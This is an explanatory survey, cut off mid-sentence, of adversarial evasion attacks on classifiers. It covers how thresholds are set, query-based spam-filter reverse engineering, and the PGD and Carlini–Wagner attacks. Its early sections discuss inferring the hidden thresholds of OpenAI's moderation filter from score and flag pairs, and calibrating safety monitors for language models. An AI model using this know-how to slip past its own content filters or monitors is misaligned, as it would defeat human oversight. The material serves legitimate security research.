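# Hard decision thresholds and soft scores in adversarial attacks on classifiers

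## Scores, thresholds and what an attacker can see

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, voice recordings into the claimed speaker and everyone else, or pictures into kinds of object. Most classifiers compute a number for the input, called the score, and act when it crosses a cut-off, called the threshold. An adversarial attack changes an input so that the classifier gets it wrong, as when a spammer rewords a message until it reaches the inbox.

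Attackers differ in what they know about the two steps. Some have the whole model and can compute any score. Others see scores but not the threshold, or see only whether the message got through. With a single input, a fixed limit on the change and a perfect search, an attacker who knows the exact threshold does no better than one who just pushes the score as low as possible. Real attacks fail to meet at least one of these conditions, and how much knowing the threshold helps depends on which.

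### From input to decision

Here s(x) is the score of an input x, and τ is the threshold. A higher score means a more suspicious input, except in a few cases that reverse the direction, and the system flags x when s(x) ≥ τ. The decision is only whether x is flagged, and doesn't include a number.

OpenAI's content filter for software developers shows both its scores and its decisions. For each text or image, the model returns an overall flag, along with a flag and a score for each category of harm, according to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026). Scores run from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the model is more confident that the content belongs in the category. In an example from OpenAI's guide to the service, *Moderation*, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and 0.38 for graphic violence, which is not.

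The guide lists no thresholds. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user describes an image that the filter flagged for violence at a score of only 0.35, and another complains that OpenAI does not publish the cut-offs. These are users' accounts, and the model may have changed between the two examples. If it did not, the categories must have different thresholds, since 0.35 was enough for violence and 0.38 was too little for graphic violence. Anyone who can see both scores and flags can narrow down a hidden threshold τ, because each pair gives either an upper or a lower bound on it.

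Developers can add their own threshold. The wrapper that Mozilla.ai documents in *OpenAI Moderation* rejects a text when OpenAI's filter flags it or when the highest category score exceeds a value that the application sets. The developer knows this value but not OpenAI's threshold, and a person typing into the application may know neither. OpenAI warns that it keeps upgrading the model, so policies that rely on the scores may need recalibration.

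### Where the threshold comes from

A value such as 0.4 means little on its own, so operators often start from the number of false alarms they can tolerate. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that the system flags:

FPR(τ) = P( s(x) ≥ τ | x is harmless )

Raising τ lowers the share of harmless inputs that are flagged. To set τ, the operator scores a collection of harmless inputs and chooses a value that only the permitted share of the scores exceed. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) does this with 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, setting each monitor's threshold at the score that flags 1% of them. On a second pool, built with the same filters from a different collection of conversations, the same thresholds flag between 2.0% and 3.6%. A threshold therefore depends on the sample used to set it as well as on the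 classifier.

Luck in the sample matters even when later inputs come from the same source. The obvious rule is to set τ so that the sample's false positive rate equals the permitted rate α, but *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates by simulation that this rule fails to hold the true rate under α. In a large sample the true rate ends up above the limit about half the time. The proposed repair, the umbrella algorithm, appears step by step in the supplement by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*. The operator sorts the scores of n held-out harmless inputs and considers putting τ at the k-th smallest. The probability that the true false positive rate then exceeds α is at most

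v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The operator takes the smallest k for which v(k) is no larger than δ, the risk of a violation that the operator will accept. With 10,000 inputs, α at 1% and δ at 10%, this leaves fewer than 90 scores above τ where the obvious rule leaves 100. Small samples may allow no such k at all. The condition in *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) is n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α), which comes to 230 harmless inputs for the same α and δ, and to 2,302 if the operator wants a false positive rate of 0.1%.

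Lowering the false positive rate also means catching fewer harmful inputs. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this tradeoff by plotting the share of harmful inputs caught against the share of harmless inputs flagged at each value of τ. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations for signs of a harmful answer, provides two points on such a curve. It picks the threshold that catches the most harmful answers within their first 16 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) while keeping false alarms within a set limit. For the model Qwen3-8B, a limit of 5% gives τ = 2.39 and catches 77% of the harmful calibration answers, while a limit of 10% gives τ = 1.39 and catches 90%. For another model, Gemma-4-E4B-it, the same limits give thresholds of 3.56 and 2.66.

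The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it does not depend on τ. Any rescaling of the scores that keeps their order changes every threshold but leaves the curve the same, so a published curve does not reveal τ.

A published false positive rate reveals more, because an attacker who has the model can estimate τ by repeating the calibration on their own harmless data. The two pools of chatbot messages suggest how far off that estimate might be. A threshold that flags 1% of the second pool flags only 0.2% to 0.5% of the first. If the operator calibrated on the first pool and the attacker on the second, the attacker's estimate of τ would be too high, and they would stop too early, with an input that the system still flags.

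### Changing an input

An adversarial input, or adversarial example, is an input that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong. The perturbation is the difference x′ − x between the altered input x′ and the original x. An attacker who could rewrite an email without limit could always get past a spam filter by sending something that is no longer spam, so an attack needs a budget, the largest change the attacker may make. A budget may also limit the number of queries, where a query is one input submitted to the system to see its output.

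A distance d(x, x′) measures the size of the change, and the choice of distance affects the attack. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) compares the four usual distances, L0, L1, L2 and L∞. Suppose the attacker alters three pixels of an image by 10 units each. The L0 distance is the number of altered pixels, 3. L1 is the sum of the changes, 30, and L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 17.3. L∞ is the largest single change, 10. An L0 limit therefore allows large changes to a few pixels, while an L∞ limit allows a small change to every pixel.

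Attackers who have the model usually find their perturbations with the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each input feature increases. For a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, the gradient is the list of weights. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack that takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moves back to the edge of the permitted region if the step left it, and repeats until the score stops falling. The search can stall in a flat region while the input is still above the threshold, so a successful perturbation may exist even when the attack fails.

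### The attacker's two problems

Attackers can aim for the smallest change that escapes the flag, or for the lowest score within a fixed budget ε:

**Smallest change:** minimise d(x, x′) subject to s(x′) < τ

**Lowest score:** minimise s(x′) subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε

The threshold τ appears only in the smallest-change problem. A known-threshold attack uses τ to solve that problem, while a score-only attack solves the lowest-score problem without using τ. Overshoot is how far a score-only attack goes past the point where the decision changes. With perfect search and the same budget, the two attacks succeed on exactly the same inputs, which is easy to prove for the linear spam filter.

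*AttackBench* (2024) calls the two kinds of attack minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks. It considers the minimum-norm problem harder because the attack must find a valid adversarial example and then shrink it. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls fixed-budget attacks maximum-confidence attacks.

Researchers disagree about which problem a realistic attacker solves. Biggio and colleagues grant that an input that only just crosses the boundary is technically enough, but object that the defender can defeat it by adjusting the threshold slightly. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, go further and call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace this idea to research on image networks, where researchers wanted to know how unstable the networks were, whereas those studying spam and malware wanted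 to know whether an attacker would evade detection. They argue that an attacker who can change an input up to a given limit has every reason to use the full amount.

That is a good argument for attackers who worry that the threshold may move and who lose nothing by using the whole budget. It is weaker where each additional change has a downside for the attacker, and it does not settle how to test a defence. A tester who records the smallest successful change for each input can work out the attack's success rate at every budget, while a run at one fixed ε gives the result only for that ε. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) still finds tests at a single budget brittle, and repeats an older warning that they can make a failed attack look like real robustness.

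Knowing the threshold can also help an attacker who is working on a batch of examples. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) considers a defence that accepts only confident predictions, so the attacker must push the confidence of a wrong answer above a threshold t. Only an attacker who knows t can tell which examples have already passed it and spend limited computing time on the rest.

### Two meanings of "hard"

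A hard threshold is the exact score at which the system acts. In a "hard-label" attack, the attacker sees only the system's decisions, such as whether a message got through, and usually does not know the threshold τ, despite the shared word "hard". Knowing that τ is 2.39, for example, would not help much, because the attacker cannot see the scores that their messages receive.

Label-only attacks can still work on the smallest-change problem, because one query shows whether x′ meets the constraint s(x′) < τ. *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* states the constraint without a score or threshold, requiring only that the decision on x′ differ from the decision on x. An attacker who sees only labels can therefore get very close to the boundary without learning τ.

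White-box attackers, who know the model and can compute its scores and gradients, may still not know the threshold τ. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines white-box attacks by full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). Biggio and Roli list the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Neither list includes the threshold as a separate item, so the term "white-box" leaves open whether the attacker knows it. In Biggio and colleagues' set-up, the threshold doesn't need to be listed, because the classifier switches at a score of zero and training has absorbed the cut-off into the constant term. But if an operator calibrates τ after training, on a private sample of harmless inputs, and stores it separately, someone who copies the model file gets all the weights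 but not the threshold.

### What the system gives back

For attackers without the model, everything depends on the replies. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, surveyed 164 attacks on image classifiers whose internals the attacker cannot see, and sorted them by the attacker's assumed access. They ask first whether the attacker can query the target at all before submitting the final input. A malware author whose program must pass a scanner on a victim's machine may have no such chance. Where queries are possible, the taxonomy distinguishes three kinds of feedback:

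- Hard-label: the system returns only the predicted label, like a face-recognition tool that answers match or mismatch.
- Top-k: it returns scores for the k most likely labels, which is common in commercial services with thousands of labels.
- Complete confidence vector: it returns a score for every label.

Two further dimensions are how closely the attacker's initial data resembles the target's training data and whether there is enough of it to train a useful substitute model. The survey found many attacks that assume bare labels or complete scores, but only one that explicitly addressed top-k feedback, although Suya and colleagues consider this the most likely situation for a deployed service. NIST uses a coarser classification, separating score-based attacks, which use returned scores, from decision-based attacks, which use only final labels and are the same as the label-only attacks described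 above.

The taxonomy has no dimension for the threshold, and for image classifiers it hardly needs one. An image classifier picks the label with the highest score, so its decision changes when the top label's lead over the runner-up falls to zero, a threshold that every attacker knows. For detectors with a tuned cut-off, however, the threshold needs a column beside the other three. An attack is partially black-box when the attacker has some of these four items but not others.

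| Model | Scores | Decisions | Threshold | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Computable | Computable | Known | Linear spam filter; classifier guarded by a known detector |
| Known | Computable | Computable | Zero lead, fixed by the rule | Image classifier known in full |
| Hidden | All or the top few | Returned | Zero lead, fixed by the rule | Image classification service |
| Hidden | None | Returned | No readable scale to apply it to | The same service returning bare labels |
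| Hidden | Returned but altered | Returned unaltered | Same decisions, distorted scale | Service that disguises its scores |
| Hidden | Returned | Returned | Hidden | Speaker verification |
| Decoder known | Computable | Not available in advance | Hidden | Watermark detection |
| Varies | Varies | Varies | Random or recomputed | Intrusion or novelty detector |

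## What a known threshold is worth against a linear spam filter

A linear spam filter is simple enough that the whole attack fits into a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the filter describes each message by two features, x₁ and x₂, which measure how much of two kinds of sales language the message contains. The score is

s(x) = w·x = 3x₁ + 4x₂, with weights w = (3, 4),

and the filter flags any message that scores at least τ = 5. A spammer's message has the features (1.2, 2.1). It scores 3.6 + 8.4 = 12, so the filter flags it.

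Changing the features by δ changes the score by w·δ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of L2 length r lowers the score by at most ‖w‖r, where ‖w‖ = √(3² + 4²) = 5. The spammer gets the full drop by moving directly against the weights, along (−0.6, −0.8), so the lowest score within distance r is 12 − 5r. Lowering the score from 12 to 5 requires a distance of 7/5 = 1.4 and moves the message to (0.36, 0.98). The filter still flags a score of exactly 5, so the spammer has to move slightly further.

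To evade the filter with the smallest change in L1 distance, the spammer lowers only x₂, the feature with the larger weight, by 7/4 = 1.75. For the smallest change in L∞ distance, the spammer lowers both features by 1.

Suppose the spammer knows the weights but not the threshold τ, and considers every value between 2 and 8 equally likely. To be certain of getting through, the spammer must lower the score to 2, which requires an L2 distance of 10/5 = 2.0. A distance of 1.4 lowers the score to 5, which is enough only if τ is above 5, a probability of 0.5. A spammer who knew τ would need a distance of (12 − τ)/5, which averages 1.4 over the same range. Knowing the threshold therefore reduces the distance by 0.6 on average, or 30%, for a spammer who insists on certainty.

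### A fixed budget removes the advantage

The saving disappears if the spammer has a fixed budget and no reason to use less than all of it. With a budget of 1.6, the lowest score in reach is 12 − 8 = 4. A score-only attack lowers the score to 4 and gets through if τ is above 4. A spammer who knows τ can't get below 4 either, so they get through in the same cases.

This holds for any classifier. Let A be the set of inputs that the attacker's budget allows, and let x* be the input in A with the lowest score. If any input x′ in A escapes the flag, then

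s(x*) ≤ s(x′) < τ,

so x* escapes as well. If x* does not escape, nothing else in A can, because everything else in A scores at least as high.

The proof also applies to nonlinear filters and to any distance measure, provided that A has a lowest-scoring member, the attacker finds it, and the threshold does not change in response to what the attacker submits. The threshold can be random if it is drawn independently of the input, because x* does at least as well as x′ for every value of τ.

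Knowing τ can help once the attacker's situation departs from this picture, and there are several ways for that to happen:

- The attacker wants to keep the change small. With a budget of 2.4, a score-only attack drives the spammer's score to 0 and uses all 2.4, although 1.4 would have been enough.
- Several inputs, or several constraints, share one budget. Whatever the attacker spends on overshoot for one of them is no longer available for the others.
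- The search is imperfect. It may stop above the threshold, and only an attacker who knows τ can tell that it has.
- Overshoot carries a penalty. If a second rule flagged messages that scored below 1 as suspiciously clean, the score-only attack with a budget of 2.4 would run straight into it.
- The attacker has no access to scores, and so cannot minimise them directly.

Gradient attacks can stall in flat regions, so Biggio and colleagues add a term to the objective that draws the search towards known legitimate examples. The attack then needs more changes to the input to reach the same score, but it is less likely to get stuck while the classifier still flags the input. An attacker who knows the cut-off could run the plain search first and use the modified search only on the inputs that failed.

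### Three messages and one budget

The loss can be total when messages share a budget. Suppose a spammer has 3.2 units of effort to divide among three messages that score 6, 7 and 12, and the filter's threshold is 5. The third message has many easily replaced phrases, so a unit of effort lowers its score by 2, compared with 1 for either of the others.

| Message | Starting score | Drop per unit of effort | Effort to reach 5 | Score after minimising the sum |
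|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 1 | 1.0 | 6 |
| Second | 7 | 1 | 2.0 | 7 |
| Third | 12 | 2 | 3.5 | 5.6 |

A spammer who knows τ uses just over 1 unit of effort on the first message and just over 2 on the second, and gets both through with a little effort left over. A spammer who minimises the sum of the scores puts all the effort into the third message, where each unit lowers the score by twice as much. This lowers the sum from 25 to 18.6, compared with about 22 for the spammer who knows τ, but gets no messages through.

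A spammer who wants to get as many messages as possible past the filter should start with the one that needs the least effort, (score − τ) / (drop per unit), which depends on the threshold τ. A spammer who minimises the sum of the scores ranks messages by the drop per unit alone.

### When the spammer can only guess the threshold

A spammer who is unsure about τ can do better than minimise the raw scores. If F(t) is the spammer's probability that τ is at most t, then an altered message x′ gets through with probability

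P(τ > s(x′)) = 1 − F(s(x′)).

For someone certain that τ is 5, this function is a step, equal to 1 for scores below 5 and 0 from 5 upwards. For the spammer who thinks τ is uniform between 2 and 8, it is a straight line, (8 − s)/6, falling from 1 at a score of 2 to 0 at a score of 8. If the belief about τ is bell-shaped, the function is an S-shaped curve, similar to the smoothed losses that attacks on image classifiers use in place of the yes-or-no decision.

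Similarly, in decision theory, *Expected Utility without Utility* (Castagnoli and Li Calzi, 1995) interprets the expected utility of a lottery as the probability that it outperforms another, independent lottery. In the spam example, the uncertain threshold takes the place of the second lottery, and 1 − F is the utility of a score. A soft objective can therefore be right for an attacker with a particular belief about τ. For instance, minimising the sum of scores is right for a spammer who thinks τ is uniform over a range that covers every score the messages might have.

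With τ uniform between 2 and 8, it is the wrong objective for the three messages. The first 2 units of effort on the third message only lower its score from 12 to 8, where the filter is still certain to flag it. Spending all 3.2 units on that message raises the expected number of messages that get through from 0.5 to 0.9, while dividing them in any way between the first two raises it to 1.03. A spammer who learned τ before dividing the effort would get 1.63 messages through on average, 0.6 more than the best division without knowing the exact threshold.

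Beliefs also affect whether an attack is worth making. Suppose getting the single message through is worth V to the spammer and each unit of change costs c. A spammer who knows that τ is 5 attacks whenever V is more than 1.4c. With the uniform belief, the first 0.8 units of change achieve nothing, and each further unit up to 2.0 adds the same amount to the chance of success. The spammer therefore has no reason to stop partway, and makes all 2.0 units of change if V is more than 2c and none otherwise. If V is 1.7c, hiding the threshold would deter a spammer who would attack if they knew it.

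Uncertainty about the score has much the same effect. In the limited-knowledge setting of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker can't compute the target's score, so they train a substitute classifier on similar data, labeled with the target's decisions where possible. If the substitute's scores are too low by e, the attacker in effect faces a threshold of τ − e, so some overshoot is sensible. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) uses maximum-confidence attacks for this reason. They are more likely to fool a model the attacker has not seen, but they require larger changes. A real substitute's error varies between inputs, so no single e describes it fully.

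### Finding the boundary from decisions alone

Spammers who can open an account behind the filter can find the threshold by sending themselves test messages. If they know the weights, they know which direction requires the smallest change and only have to find how far to move the message. That distance lies between 0.8 and 2.0 if τ is between 2 and 8. Each test halves the interval, so seven tests narrow it to less than 0.01. Knowing τ exactly therefore saves about seven queries for this message.

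Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, hide the weights as well. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it does not, and can ask for the decision on any other. Every message x has a cost,

a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the message that the spammer would most like to send and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the lowest cost of any message that the filter lets through. Lowd and Meek call the attacker's task adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A family of classifiers is ACRE k-learnable if some algorithm always finds an unflagged message that costs at most k times the MAC. The number of queries may grow only polynomially with the number of features and with the length of the description of the classifier and the two starting messages.

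If the features are continuous, the algorithm for a linear filter has four steps:

1. Start from the flagged message and change its features one at a time to match the unflagged message. At some point the decision flips, and the feature that flipped it must have a non-zero weight. With n features this takes at most n queries.
2. Treat that weight as having size 1, since only relative weights matter. Use a binary search on the feature to find an unflagged message very close to the boundary.
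3. Move the same feature one unit further from the boundary, so that the message scores about 1 below the threshold. For every other feature, find the change that flips the decision. A feature that needs to move by only half a unit has twice the weight.
4. Go back to the message xᵃ and change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, using another search to find the smallest change that gets it through.

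The attacker needs to change only one feature, the one that lowers the score most per unit of cost, because the score and the cost are both linear. Lowd and Meek prove that the cost of the resulting attack is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimal adversarial cost (MAC), for any ε > 0 the attacker chooses.

Against the filter with weights (3, 4), and with equal costs for the two features, the attacker would learn that the weights are in the ratio 3 to 4, change x₂ and stop near 1.75. They could not learn that τ is 5 from any number of queries, because a filter with weights (6, 8) and a threshold of 10 makes the same decision on every message.

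Many spam filters use features that record only whether a word is present, which makes the weights much harder to learn. Lowd and Meek show that even deciding whether a feature can ever affect the decision is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. A feature with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of the other weights adds up almost exactly to the threshold, and finding such a combination is a hard problem called subset sum.

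However, the spammer doesn't need to know the weights. The algorithm for yes-or-no features starts from an unflagged message and tries to make it more like the message the spammer wants to send. It undoes any single change it can without triggering the flag, and replaces any two changes with one other change where that works, until neither is possible. If every change counts equally, the result has at most twice as many changes as the best solution. If it had more, the best change in the optimal solution would lower the spam score more than the two weakest changes in the current one, and the algorithm would have found that replacement.

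### The experiments on Hotmail spam

Lowd and Meek tested an optimised version of the algorithm on two linear filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, which recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The filters used almost 290,000 yes-or-no features. One was a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, a form of logistic regression. Lowd and Meek set each threshold so that the filter flagged 10% of legitimate test mail, though they say that inconsistent labels inflate this figure.

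The simulated spammer could change only words from one of three lists, at a cost of one per word. The first list held 23,000 dictionary words, the second held the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, and the third held 1,000 English words chosen at random. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and list.

| Word list | Filter | Median words changed | Median cost relative to the optimum | Median queries | Most queries |
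|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

Lowd and Meek computed the optimum from the filter's actual weights, so it is the lowest cost a spammer could achieve knowing both the weights and the threshold. Hiding both raised the median cost by only 10% to 17%, and the cost never rose by more than 50%. The main burden on the spammer was the number of queries. Even the easiest combination took thousands of test emails for a single message, and the hardest run took more than six million. Lowd and Meek note that they designed the algorithm to be easy to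 analyse, and that a spammer with domain knowledge could manage with far fewer queries.

These figures leave out the runs that failed at the start. In 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, the spammer never found a word that flipped the decision, because they could swap only words in the email's body, and other features outweighed them. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually get around this by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

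A spammer with many messages to send can spread the queries across them by building a reusable list of words. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, study spammers who add words typical of legitimate mail. They rescale each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scores exactly 1 above the threshold. Adding a word with a weight of −0.01 then moves that message 1% of the way to the threshold, and adding any list of words whose weights sum to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

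With test queries, a spammer needs to add about 30 words to get the median spam message past the filter. Without feedback, a spammer who chooses the words well needs at most 150. The best method without feedback picks words that are much more frequent in ordinary English than in spam. With Reuters news articles as the sample of ordinary English, this method needs 112 words to get the median message past the naive Bayes filter and 735 to get it past the maximum entropy filter. Adding random dictionary words makes a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers were already adding them.

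Without feedback, the spammer also can't tell when to stop adding words. A list just long enough for the median blocked message is longer than necessary for half of the blocked messages and too short for the other half. In a brief trial, Lowd and Meek found the filters more vulnerable with the false positive rate at 5% instead of 10%. This is to be expected, because a lower false positive rate requires a higher threshold, so a flagged message's score doesn't have to drop as far to get through.

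Their preliminary tests suggest that frequent retraining is an effective defence, especially with extra copies of the most recent examples. Retraining can change both the weights and the boundary, so a word list that the spammer used queries to find may soon stop being useful.

### Filters with a convex region

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extends the theory beyond linear filters. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A convex-inducing classifier divides the feature space into flagged and unflagged inputs, and at least one of these two sets is convex. Linear filters qualify, and so do anomaly detectors that flag only inputs outside a sphere around normal behaviour.

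The attacker again wants an unflagged input that costs at most 1 + ε times the minimum. A family of classifiers is "ε-IMAC searchable" if the number of queries grows only polynomially with D, the number of features, and L, the number of steps in a binary search on the cost. If the attacker starts with a lower bound C⁺ and an upper bound C⁻ on the minimum cost, then

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉.

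For bounds that differ by a factor of 16 and a target of 1% above the minimum, L is only 9.

The easier case is a convex flagged set with changes measured by L1 distance. All messages within distance C of the original form a diamond-shaped region with 2D corners, where D is the number of features. At each corner, the attacker has changed a single feature. If the filter flags every corner, then by convexity it flags everything inside, so the attacker must make a change larger than C. If a corner gets through, the attacker has found a change of size C that evades the filter. Either result gives a new lower or upper bound on the smallest change that works, and the attacker next tests the geometric mean of the two bounds.

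The search converges quickly for the filter with weights (3, 4). Suppose the attacker knows that the minimum cost is between 1 and 2. The first trial, at √2 ≈ 1.41, gives a lowest corner score of 6.34, and the filter flags all four corners. The next, at 1.68, gives 5.27, which is still too high. At 1.83 the score is 4.66 and the message gets through. After three trials the minimum must be between 1.68 and 1.83, and the true value is 1.75.

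With 1,000 features and L = 9, this method needs at most 18,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues reduce the number by searching one direction for several steps before checking the others, so that each round either narrows the bounds substantially or rules out a direction. This lowers the order of growth from L·D to L + √L·D, and the bound for the same example to about 14,000. They also prove that any method needs at least as many queries as the larger of D and L in the worst case, or 1,000 in this example. For linear filters, the refined search improves on the bound for Lowd and Meek's method of estimating the weights.

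If the unflagged set is the convex one, checking the corners no longer works, because the lowest-cost solution may lie between them. The attacker can instead take random walks inside the unflagged set and repeatedly cut away the parts where the cost is too high. The number of queries grows as D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is polynomial, but for 1,000 features D⁵ is 10¹⁵, far more queries than any email provider would allow.

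The distance can matter more than the classifier. With L2 costs and a convex flagged set, Nelson and colleagues prove that every algorithm needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1),

in the worst case. For 100 features and a target of 10% above the minimum, that is more than 10³⁷. The bound covers the whole family of convex flagged sets, including rounded ones where the nearest way out could be in almost any direction. A spammer who knows that the filter is linear has a much easier problem, because a straight boundary has the same cheapest direction everywhere.

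An efficient search does not require the attacker to reconstruct the classifier. Learning a general convex boundary can take exponentially many queries, but finding one small change that gets a message across it may take only polynomially many, because most of the boundary is irrelevant to a single message.

The paper is purely theoretical. Nelson and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the features, can query any point in the feature space, and always gets a correct answer from a filter that does not change. They caution that a real spammer has to send actual emails, and there may be no email with the features the algorithm needs to test. Queries that start from the message the spammer wants to send also make the spammer's intentions easier to spot. They leave open whether the search would still be feasible against a filter that learns from the queries as they arrive.

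## An image classifier known in full

Lowd and Meek's spammers had to send test messages to find the filter's cut-off. An image classifier's cut-off is known in advance, because it is always where two labels' scores tie. An attacker who also has the weights can compute every score and gradient, but must still choose whether to stop at the tie or continue past it. The right choice depends on whether the model they have is the one they will attack.

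### The decision as a margin

A neural network for images computes a number, called a logit, for each label. If Zᵢ(x) is the logit of label i for the image x, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

Fᵢ(x) = exp(Zᵢ(x)) / Σⱼ exp(Zⱼ(x)).

The network picks the label with the highest probability, which is also the label with the highest logit. If the correct label is y, its margin is its lead over the strongest rival:

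s(x) = Z_y(x) − max Zᵢ(x), with the maximum taken over all labels i other than y.

In this section the score is the margin, and the threshold τ is 0. A high score means the classifier is firmly right, and the attacker wants to push the score below 0. If a picture of a cat has logits of 9 for cat, 6 for dog and 5 for fox, its margin is 9 − 6 = 3.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack requires a particular wrong label t. In a targeted attack, the attacker therefore lowers the highest-scoring other label's lead over t.

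The wrong label with the highest score is not always the one that takes the least change to reach. Suppose that the cat's lead of 3 over the dog falls by 1 for each unit of change to the image, while its lead of 4 over the fox falls by 4. Reaching the dog takes 3 units and reaching the fox takes only 1, but an attack that follows the gradient of the margin starts towards the dog. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, regard an untargeted attack as a faster and often less accurate substitute for attacking every wrong label in turn and keeping the result closest to the original image.

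Doubling all the logits doubles the margin but leaves every decision the same. Whether a margin of 3 is large therefore depends on the scale of the model's logits, but a margin of 0 is a tie in any model.

### Why the cut-off gives no direction

The decision is a step function of the image, equal to 1 where the classifier is right and 0 where it is wrong. A tiny change to the image almost never changes the decision, so the gradient is zero everywhere except on the boundary, where it is undefined. An attacker who knows that the cut-off is exactly zero therefore still doesn't know which pixels to brighten.

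The direction has to come from a surrogate loss, a smooth function that the attacker optimises in place of the decision. One option is the margin itself. Another is the cross-entropy, −log F_y(x), which is the loss that most classifiers minimise in training and which the attacker tries to raise. With only two labels, the cross-entropy equals log(1 + e⁻ˢ), and its gradient with respect to the margin s has size

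1 / (1 + eˢ).

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.047 at a margin of 3, about 2 × 10⁻⁹ at a margin of 20, and 0.95 at a margin of −3. The loss therefore gives a weak signal while the classifier is confident and right and a strong one once it is wrong, so an attacker who maximises it has no reason to stop at the decision boundary.

The search is still approximate when the cut-off is known. *Adversarial Frontiers* points out that the smallest-change problem has no closed-form solution for these models, so attackers solve it iteratively. Each successful run gives an upper bound on the minimum distance, and a better solver might find a smaller change.

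### Projected gradient descent

The usual attack with a fixed budget is projected gradient descent. Suppose the budget is an L∞ limit of ε, so that no pixel may change by more than ε. The attack then works as follows:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random image within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Move each pixel by a small step η, up or down, whichever lowers the margin.
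4. If a pixel has moved more than ε from its original value, or has left the valid range, put it back at the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2.

With the margin as the loss, each round computes

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ − η · sign(∇s(xₖ)) ),

where Π is the projection. If a pixel starts at 0.50, ε is 0.03 and η is 0.01, three steps in the same direction take it to 0.47. A fourth would take it to 0.46, and the projection returns it to 0.47. For an L2 budget, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, rescaled to length η, instead of using only the signs.

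None of these steps uses the threshold. The version in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* stops when the objective is barely changing, typically after about a hundred rounds. An attacker could use the threshold by checking the sign of s after each round and stopping as soon as it is negative. For a single image and a fixed budget, this saves computing time, but a perfect search would succeed on the same images with or without the check, as in the spam filter example.

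Real searches get stuck, so attackers restart them from other points. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* runs its attacks on nonlinear classifiers a second time, starting from a random example of the opposite class projected into the permitted region.

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the attack for defence, by training a network on the altered images in place of the originals. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that, for a smooth enough loss, the gradient at the worst image within the budget is also the right gradient for reducing the worst-case loss. The defender therefore looks for the image with the highest loss instead of stopping at the decision boundary. Biggio and Roli note that attacks of this kind had been used against other classifiers for years before researchers rediscovered them for deep networks.

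### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner start from the smallest-change problem. They want the image closest to x that the network gives the label t, and they replace this yes-or-no condition with a function f that is zero or less when the network picks t. They then add f to the distance as a penalty:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

where δ is the change to the image and c is a positive weight. The function they settled on is

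f(x′) = max( max Zᵢ(x′) − Z_t(x′), −κ ),

where the inner maximum runs over all labels except t. The first term is the lead of the strongest other label over the target. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so once the target leads by κ, a larger lead no longer improves the objective, and the solver can only improve it by shrinking the change.

For an untargeted attack, *Torchattacks* (2020), a software library, replaces the first term with the margin s. Suppose that s starts at 6 and falls by 4 for each unit of L2 distance r. The attacker then minimises

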